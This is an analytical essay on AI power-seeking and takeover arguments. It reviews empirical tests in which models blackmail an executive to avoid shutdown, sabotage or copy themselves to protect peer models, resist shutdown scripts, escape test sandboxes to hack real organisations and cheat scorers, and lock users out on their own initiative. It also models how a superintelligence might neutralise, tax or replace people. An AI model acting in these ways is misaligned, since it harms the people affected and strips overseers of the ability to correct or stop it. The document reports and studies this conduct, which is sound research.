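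Critics of a draft of the paper objected to how it compared plans. Suppose an AI has six possible plans, five of which begin with gathering resources. If its desires are random, the best plan will begin with gathering resources five times out of six. Comparing the plans two at a time doesn't reveal this bias, because each plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the related point that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would involve a sequence of them.

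Gallow replied to critics that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that anyone who disliked his probability distribution over desires should explain which one they would use instead. That is a fair demand to make of both sides. The theorems have the same gap, because nobody has a well-supported account of how likely training is to produce each goal.

### Would a capable AI have scruples?

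Carlsmith had already considered the objection that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. He replied that they do pursue it when it takes little effort. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. A superintelligence might find many kinds of power about as easy to get. But crossing the street doesn't hurt anybody, so this only partly answers Thorstad, who used the example of a bank robbery, which has victims.

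Carlsmith discusses a closer case, murder, in a footnote. People rarely consider killing someone to get what they want, but murder also rarely serves their goals, because they find it abhorrent and face many other constraints. He expects that people consider it much more often in violent and lawless places, where it does serve their goals. Training might produce an AI that never considers seizing power, but he thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the AI would have to understand what power could do for its goals and consistently ignore this when making plans. An AI that cared about people could instead consider the plan and reject it. Carlsmith also says this part of the argument is one of the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

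Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step, the claim that extreme power would be useful at all. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument, whether an act promotes a goal depends on what we compare it with, and extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than a moderate amount. Trying to disempower humanity would also have drawbacks, which might outweigh the benefits.

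They reply that the answer depends on the AI's goal. An AI told to help someone have fun tonight has little use for a second power station, but one whose goal is to maximise pleasure, with no limit in space or time, could always use another. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also argue that a sufficiently superior AI could disempower humanity easily, so it would give up little by doing so. Even if the AI had better ways to reach its goal, it might seek power as well, just as people look after their health in other ways even though they need water most.

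The argument that greater ability makes a takeover more attractive holds only for an AI with few scruples. Greater ability would reduce the effort and risk, but an AI that cared about people's freedom would also count the harm to them as a reason against a takeover, and that harm wouldn't shrink as the AI became more capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think an AI built with anything like present methods is unlikely to have such scruples. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win. Those wants may be far from what its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving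 ice cream. Similarly, they expect that an AI trained to be nice could develop "strange alien purposes" and have little use for people. On this view, concern for human freedom is a very specific thing to want, and a capable AI would lack it unless its makers knew how to instil it.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral limits much better than the simple systems in the usual examples of misalignment. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that AI would follow instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker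 evidence about what a model would do when it had something to gain. Researchers have since tested that in staged conflicts between models and people.

### Where the two sides part

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that anyone has shown that AI systems would pursue it at humanity's expense. This mainly challenges Carlsmith's premises that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones and that misaligned ones will seek power on a large scale. Kraus also questions the premise that they would succeed, since people could tighten security and use other AI systems to monitor them. Carlsmith, Dung and MIRI dispute the assumption that an AI would have something like ordinary human restraint. Much human restraint depends on laws and on rivals of similar strength, and a superintelligence might have little to fear from either.

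These are mostly disagreements about how AI works and what it will do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Here too, the speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over values. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, but so far it hasn't. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

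### From the off switch to everyone on Earth

Even an AI that resists interference may not seek power over people. It might seek that power if it expected free people to remain dangerous, or if it needed something they controlled. Carlsmith mentions a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to lock away ramps they didn't directly need, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. An AI in conflict with people might also take away tools it didn't want for itself. But the teams in the game could only be opponents, while people and an AI might have other ways to deal with each other.

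An AI could also have reason to seek power over some people without having reason to seek it over everyone. An AI that wanted to protect one data centre might need influence over a company or a government, but it would have little reason to control a farming village on another continent. It would have more reason to extend its control if people anywhere could build a rival superintelligence, or if its goal were open-ended and the village's land had resources it could use.

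Whether an AI could realistically get that far also affects how much instrumental convergence can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but points out that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a fortune and a seat in parliament are useful for different things. Total power would include both, and Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence is the most likely to have that chance, so the argument may be stronger for it than for the weaker systems that Carlsmith's premises also cover.

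Even if an AI controlled everyone, we still wouldn't know what it would do with them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. To predict whether an AI would confine people or kill them, we would need to know what danger they still posed and what else it wanted from the places where they lived. An AI that had already secured its control would have less to fear from people than before, and so less reason to kill them in self-defence.

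## What do present AI systems do when people stand in their way?

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can put existing AI systems in situations where a person plans to switch them off or a rule blocks their task. They have also had real accidents to study since July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

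### The break-ins of summer 2026

The models in both cases were working as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision and using tools such as a command line. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be separate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to take the test's solutions from its database. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had loosened their usual refusals to measure the most they could do, and it described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

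METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' motives using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents also tried to hide their cheating because they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it noticed. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

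Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. This is hard to explain as fear of being switched off. It fits better with Bostrom's suggestion that, for software, the goal may matter more than the survival of any one copy.

This evidence about motives is better than a company's word, but a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced what it did. The investigation also covered little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, while Greenblatt notes that OpenAI later described agents using such message boards in training since May.

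OpenAI's disclosure prompted a similar review at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. It turned up three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Claude therefore took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. What each model did when it saw signs that they were real is more revealing:

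- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. It carried on every time. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan to publish malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and went ahead, and the software ran on 15 real systems.
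- An internal research model compromised one company's application, worked out later that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence in these runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also thought Mythos 5 had behaved badly, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against inferring a trend from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

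In both companies' cases, then, the agents appear to have been trying to finish a task. They treated the organisations they broke into as obstacles or resources, and nothing suggests that they regarded anyone there as a threat. This is some support for the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an AI fearing people. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money because one step of its plan required a phone number. Omohundro's chess robot wanted money for a similar reason. But the agents didn't try to remove people's general ability to stop them, which is the step that matters most for takeover.

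Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute came a little closer to that step. The institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that deceives someone to get past an obstacle is already manipulating people, though this again happened in a test of hacking skills, where the agent was meant to break into systems.

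### How developers rate their newest models

Developers also publish overall assessments of how their models behave, and in Anthropic's, the more capable models have not scored worse. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than its predecessor, but Anthropic judged it less aligned overall than recent models in the stronger Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, found no new concerning alignment properties.

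In September, however, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents. The earliest of these had happened in April, so Anthropic had published reassuring assessments in June and July without knowing what its models had already done. These ratings also combine many kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users and helping them with misuse, so we can't infer from a low overall score how often a model would resist being switched off.

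### Protecting another AI

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect a different AI from shutdown. Machines take each other's side in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this, because saving another system doesn't necessarily help a model with its own work.

In one scenario from *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), a fictional company named OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to decommission a server, which would have ended another AI. The model had no instructions to protect anyone. It had information only about the other AI's existence and their past interactions.

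*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports results for eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight protected themselves and their peers (other AI models) in some tests, for example by slipping errors into their answers, disabling a shutdown process or trying to copy the other model elsewhere. The rates reached 99% in the most extreme condition. Models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, and protected themselves more when a peer was present. Fortune (2026) reported on an early version of this work with seven models, all of which acted to preserve the other AI.

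That last finding is the most relevant, because many copies of an AI would normally work side by side. If a model resists people more when other AIs are present, tests of a model on its own may understate the problem.

It is less clear why the models did it. They might have learned from human writing that one doesn't destroy a colleague, especially a helpful one, and applied that ordinary moral rule where their users didn't want it. The name OpenBrain might also have prompted them to behave like the AI systems in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a company of that name builds AIs that deceive their makers and eventually take over. Under either explanation the system still disobeys people, but the remedies would differ, and neither explanation involves seeing people as a danger.

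### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from an older paper, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave models control of an email account at an invented company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

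Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates but didn't bring them to zero. In a more extreme variant, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help, which would leave him to die. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

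The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and had put the affair where the model could hardly miss it. They called the lethal variant extremely contrived, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A rate of 96% therefore means that the model nearly always took the one harmful option available. It is not a forecast of how often a model would go looking for such an option in an ordinary office.

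A related criticism is that the models may have known they were being tested and done what the test seemed to call for. The results count somewhat against this. When Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's statements about its beliefs may not be accurate, but if these were, suspecting a test made it behave better. Tests that a model recognizes would then make it look safer than it is.

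The safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 also contains small examples of an AI restricting people and reporting on them. Testers gave the model evidence that its users were doing something seriously wrong, access to a command line, and an instruction to take initiative. It frequently locked the users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. Its own survival wasn't at stake. It acted against some people on behalf of others, and the instruction to take initiative helps explain why it went so far.

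### The shutdown tests and the clearer instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested 13 models without a dramatic scenario or secrets. They gave each model a list of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, they told it that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Thorstad, who examines the study in detail, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

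He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been given a task and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work. The rate dropped to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over every other one.

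Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer still. They told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

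This second result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, because a model that valued its own existence should have resisted more when it learned that the shutdown was permanent, but these models stopped resisting. Confusion about which instruction came first explains the pattern better. But it doesn't explain the blackmail, where the model understood what people wanted and acted against it. The two experiments probably measured different things, and the term "resisting shutdown" is too broad to describe both.

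Clearer instructions only partly solve the problem. Most people who give an AI a job won't think to tell it to let itself be switched off, and Grok 4 needed that instruction in the strongest terms. If a system resists whenever its orders are ambiguous, someone has to foresee the ambiguity, which is easy in a maths quiz but much harder in a project that runs for months.

Researchers have also tried to train AI agents not to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained small agents to collect coins in a grid where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The training rewarded the agents for collecting coins well in whatever time they had, but gave them no reason to prefer more time or less. The agents learned to behave almost exactly as intended, choosing more or less at random whether to press the button.

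Thorstad objects that such indifference is wasteful. An agent should usually press the button if the extra time would let it collect a thousand coins instead of one, but these agents would still press it only about half the time. He thinks developers should know how serious the problem is before they accept that loss. Still, the experiment shows that a competent agent can lack any preference for staying on, at least in a world of a few squares.

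### Does reading about hostile AI make models hostile?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and much of what people have written about AI describes it turning on them. So a model that blackmails an executive to avoid shutdown might have reasoned that this serves its goal, or it might be continuing a familiar story in which it plays the AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult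 choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The first set of scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The second set came from textbooks and matched none of the documents, so it tested whether the models applied what they had learned to situations the documents didn't cover.

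| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly changed what the models chose, but hostile text had a much weaker effect than friendly text. The extra documents about bad AI raised the rate by only six percentage points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Random guessing would score 50%, so the first and third models were close to chance. The drop to 31% after filtering is larger, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the removal of hostile stories.

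Before releasing a raw model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this with all four models, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra hostile documents did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it.

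The scenarios offered two options and required no planning or tools, which such small models couldn't have managed anyway. They measured models' answers about what an AI would do, and a capable agent might act differently. But if the finding holds for larger models, some of what looks like self-preservation in the staged tests is a habit learned from training text. Such a habit can do as much damage as a calculated plan, but it should be easier to change, since adding good examples during only the last tenth of initial training gave most of the benefit.

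### From these tests to a superintelligence

Thorstad thinks these results are all far from a catastrophe. No lives are at stake in a maths quiz, so a model that resists shutdown during one has not chosen its own survival over human lives. He expects that a clear and urgent request would work much better when lives were at stake, because the request would be evidence that something had gone badly wrong. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on the street but drops it when told to. He also expects good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

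Two cases are awkward for this view. In the lethal variant of the blackmail test, the models let a man die, though only in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Presumably it had learned that breaking into companies is wrong, and it would have refused a plain request to do so, but it did not apply that rule in the middle of a task that seemed to permit an exception. Neither case comes close to disempowering humanity, but both weaken the assumption that a system which knows a moral rule will follow it under pressure.

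Good test results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. A weak model that accepts shutdown probably has no plan to do otherwise. A superintelligence could recognise most tests and might comply only until its chances improved, like the AI in the earlier calculation. Examining the model's internal computation might reveal this, but observing its behaviour alone would not.

We can learn even less from the tests about which methods a superintelligence would choose. In the blackmail scenario, the designers let the model send emails and gave the executive a secret. Nobody has tested how a system chooses among killing, confining, watching and bargaining when all of them are available. In all these experiments, people could also still switch the model off and train a new one, which wouldn't be true of an AI that had spread beyond their reach.

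## How dangerous, and how useful, would people still be to a superintelligence?

An AI that had spread beyond the reach of any single off switch would still run on physical machines. For now, people supply those machines with power, keep them cool and replace their parts. This gives people leverage over the AI. They are useful to it because they provide things they could withhold, and dangerous because they could harm or hinder it. Their usefulness and the danger they pose would both change as the AI grew stronger, though not necessarily at the same speed.

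### What people could do to it

The simplest way for people to attack a superintelligence is to cut its power. Data centres mostly draw electricity from grids whose human operators could disconnect them. An AI could protect itself by running copies in many places or acquiring its own generators. People might then have to black out whole regions, including their own hospitals and waterworks, and could still miss a copy.

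Sabotage is slower and harder to notice. A technician could damage a cooling system, an engineer could build faults into a batch of chips, and hackers could corrupt the AI's code. Much of this works only while the AI relies on human staff, so an AI that maintained its own machines would be less vulnerable.

Governments also have weapons. An army could bomb any data centre it could find, and a government that expected to lose everything might accept terrible damage to its own country to destroy the rest of them. Again, the attack would be less likely to succeed if the AI had many copies, especially in places that people didn't know about or couldn't reach.

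People could build a rival superintelligence without finding the first AI or getting anywhere near it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than making everything it built strong enough to withstand any future rival, or watching people closely enough to stop every attempt to build one. If he is right, even an AI that was safe from bombs and power cuts would have a reason to treat people as a threat.

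One reader replied to Soares that it would be even easier to destroy people's technology. Human biology has hardly changed in 200,000 years, and eight billion people living as their distant ancestors did wouldn't build a superintelligence anytime soon. The reader admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to survive.

An AI wouldn't need to go nearly that far, because building a rival would require advanced chips and large data centres. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the supply chain for the most advanced chips as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. An AI that controlled those companies and the existing data centres could prevent people from building a rival while leaving farms, houses and most factories alone. Soares's argument therefore gives the AI a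 reason to take away people's ability to build a rival, which is a much narrower aim than ending humanity.

This control might not last. People could hide some chips, but these would be hard to replace when they wore out, and AI Impacts estimates that the processors that run AI last only about five to seven years. People could also try to rebuild the industry in secret. More seriously, they might find a way to build a superintelligence with far less computing power, and then controlling the largest data centres would no longer be enough.

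A rival might also be unable to catch up. Another reader of Soares's post argued that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next generation of AI, so it should worry more about its own successors than about any that people build. Suppose the first AI doubles its abilities every year, and people start a rival three years later that improves at the same pace. The rival will always be one-eighth as capable. But if neither AI can improve beyond a certain ceiling, the rival will match the first AI's abilities three years after the first one stops improving, although it will probably still control fewer machines. The rival is more dangerous if progress levels off early, or if the first AI has only just begun to pull ahead.

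### Why a weak AI has the most to fear

All four dangers are greatest while the AI is weakest, when it has few copies, depends on buildings that people own, and has only a small lead over any rival. Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thought that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that for a very powerful one the danger from people would be "a rounding error". He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to protection and still have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

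In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also expects that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. An AI that had seized most power but not all of it might still see people as a slight threat to its position. But it might benefit from sparing people if that helped it keep human allies for a while.

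These are informal estimates, and Christiano's figures assume a civilisation that has already secured its industry, but their general direction seems right. A weak AI has the strongest reason to neutralise people but is the least able to do it. It would also lose the most if it succeeded, because it would still need them.

### Keeping the lights on

In 2022, Yudkowsky described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts objects that if this happened in anything like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself too. Power stations would fail without their staff, and nobody would be left to make replacements for the many parts of the grid that can break or for the AI's processors, which would wear out within several years.

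An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of success without practice. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't completely solve the problem, because the AI would still need this knowledge.

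The AI could practise first, but people would notice a machine learning to run its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade or enslave the people with the skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be considerably harder than winning over a small group, because the skilled workers are spread across the world. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would probably lack the long-term goals that made it dangerous.

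This is a good argument against a sudden massacre, but a weaker one against a gradual takeover. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that an AI could use human infrastructure until it no longer needed it. Existing robots could build better robot factories, and existing laboratories could make biological technology to the AI's designs. A reader of the AI Impacts article similarly objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't imagine being the AI and trying to solve them. Both critics accept that the AI would need people for some time. The disagreement is over how long, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

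The AI would also need only some people. The engineers who run power stations and chip factories are a tiny fraction of humanity, although they rely on many others for food, transport and spare parts. Needing these people would give the AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to leave them in charge.

The outcome may depend on whether people become less useful to a superintelligence before they become less dangerous to it. Suppose robots take over the power stations and chip factories while armies can still destroy data centres. The AI would then be at risk from people and would lose little by acting against them. If instead it is protected from attack but still needs thousands of engineers, it would have more reason to keep them at work, perhaps under guard, than to harm them.

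### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) thinks that "We don't trade with ants", a common reply to people who expect a powerful AI to trade with humanity, is mostly wrong even about ants. The suggestion is that the strong don't bargain with the weak, because the weak have nothing worth buying and the strong could take anything they did have.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing out pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted something like sugar. Meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from the carcass of a small animal, more than the weight of crumbs Grace would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony might therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner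 costs about $35 an hour.

People don't hire ants because they have no way to explain a job to them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even very simple communication would help both sides. If people could offer honey in the garden to every colony that left the kitchen, they would need less poison and the ants would live. A superintelligence could easily talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle to trade.

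Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is too favourable to people in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything better than people. Grace expects this to take time and thinks people could keep various niche uses for a while, even after AI systems became very powerful. A creature with no skills can still be worth paying to move out of the way. But an AI would pay people to move only if removing them by force were more expensive, so the payment would depend on people's ability to make trouble.

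### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists have a more general argument for trade between very unequal parties. Someone who is worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage, which means they give up less than the other party to produce something. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 engineering designs or repair 20 pumps, while a person can produce one design or repair two pumps. The machine gives up five designs for every pump it repairs. If it instead gives the person one design for each repair, it gets two pumps repaired for two designs rather than ten. The person also gains, because they finish the hour with two designs instead of the one they could have produced alone.

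*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's argument from this principle that most people might still have well-paid jobs if AI were better than them at every task, as long as the amount of AI is limited and it is more useful for other work. Smith makes an exception for the case where more energy means more computing, since it could then be advantageous to starve people and use their energy to run more AI.

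This exception is serious, because the person in the example needs food, land and energy. If the same resources could run a second machine for 12 minutes in every hour, that machine would repair four pumps an hour, twice as many as the person. The first machine would still do better by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it would do better again by replacing them. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade as long as both are there, but not that the stronger party gains from keeping the weaker one.

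Horses are the usual example of how a new technology can make others less useful. Once tractors arrived, feeding horses became a poor use of farmland, even though they could pull ploughs as well as before. Mohseni notes that the United States then lost most of its horses and mules. Soares points out that many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. He thinks cows are still common because nobody yet knows how to turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. He expects that an AI would eventually be able to do this with people, by rearranging their atoms into an even better trading partner.

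An AI could replace people by building machines that used their land and electricity. The economic argument therefore doesn't depend on taking people apart for their atoms, which would require technology that may never exist. Some readers of Soares's post doubted that it would.

### Would useful people stay free?

Even if an AI needed people, it might not need them to be free or healthy. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the same website, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that values symmetry. People's rough symmetry might not protect them, because the AI could make far more symmetrical things from the same materials. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that only people satisfied, it could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies with few resources.

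Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who are useful to a superintelligence with chickens. Hens are indispensable for producing eggs efficiently, but factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Breeders have also produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Conditions improve only when somebody with power cares about the chickens themselves. On this view, an AI that valued truth, beauty or anything else people produce would be no safer, because happy, free people are almost never the best way to get more of it.

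The comparison with hens is convincing for anything an AI could get from people without their cooperation. It is less convincing for skilled work, because an engineer can pretend not to know why a machine has failed. If making chips depends on judgement that supervisors can't check, an AI might get more from willing engineers than from prisoners. This advantage would belong mainly to people with rare skills, and would last only until the AI learned those skills itself.

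### The patient thief

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about how far self-interest could restrain an AI with no concern for people. In the model, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and must either buy or steal the zinc it needs from the people who own it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

At first, people can punish an AI for stealing zinc. They will do so if punishing it would harm them less than letting it keep the zinc, and an AI that expects punishment will buy the zinc instead. This is ordinary law enforcement, and it ends when the AI becomes too strong to punish.

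Next, Thompson supposes several superintelligences, each of which controls its own area but can't take zinc from the others. If one steals everything, people can move to another's territory and take much of their productive capacity with them. It may take only part of what they make so that they stay. If there is only one superintelligence, or if the rivals cooperate, people have nowhere to go. But the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler does better by taxing subjects than by plundering them.

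The last two cases lead to the same calculation. Suppose that stealing everything gives the AI 100 units of zinc this year but only 20 in each later year, while a tax brings in 60 every year. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tax is worth 60 / (1 − 0.99) = 6,000 units in total, and theft is worth only 100 + 0.99 × 20 / 0.01 = 2,080. In general, the AI prefers the tax if

γ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

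where γ is its discount factor, *S* is what it gets from stealing everything in the first year, *s* is what it can take in each later year, and *T* is the yearly tax. With these numbers, any discount factor of at least 0.5 is enough. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient than that, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

In the final case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 units to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people and using its time elsewhere is worth 40 now. The AI will pay if it values a reward on delivery at 80% or more of the same reward today. Thompson adapted this case from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa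 traded with bandits. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is too impatient to wait and that people can't punish or escape from.

Thompson's result depends mainly on the assumption that people's future output remains the best thing the AI can get from their resources. Thompson supports this with comparative advantage, suggesting that the AI would rather spend its computing power on interstellar engineering than on making zinc. But suppose the AI could take everything this year and install machines that produce 70 units in each later year. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, this plan is worth 7,030 units before subtracting what installation uses, so it beats the tax if installation uses less than 1,030 units. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up at most 50 units to install them. A more patient AI is therefore more willing to replace people in this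 case, whereas patience protected them in Thompson's version.

The other cases have similar limits. People can flee to a rival superintelligence, but they can't take land or sunlight with them, and Thompson assumes that the rival would take less from them than the AI they had left. The threat to stop producing works only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson considers enslavement and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output. That may be true, but the model explains only why an AI might not take everything, and people could still lose all control over their lives.

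Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through something like pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. It isn't clear what they could pay with, since an AI that wanted nothing they had would have no use for the payment.

### When trade would leave people better off

Mohseni's model includes both the AI's need for people and the harm they can do to it. It also sets a higher standard than Thompson's, because it asks when a bargain with the AI would leave people better off than they were before AI existed. Mohseni uses these quantities:

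- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI with θ = 0 can do nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them at all.
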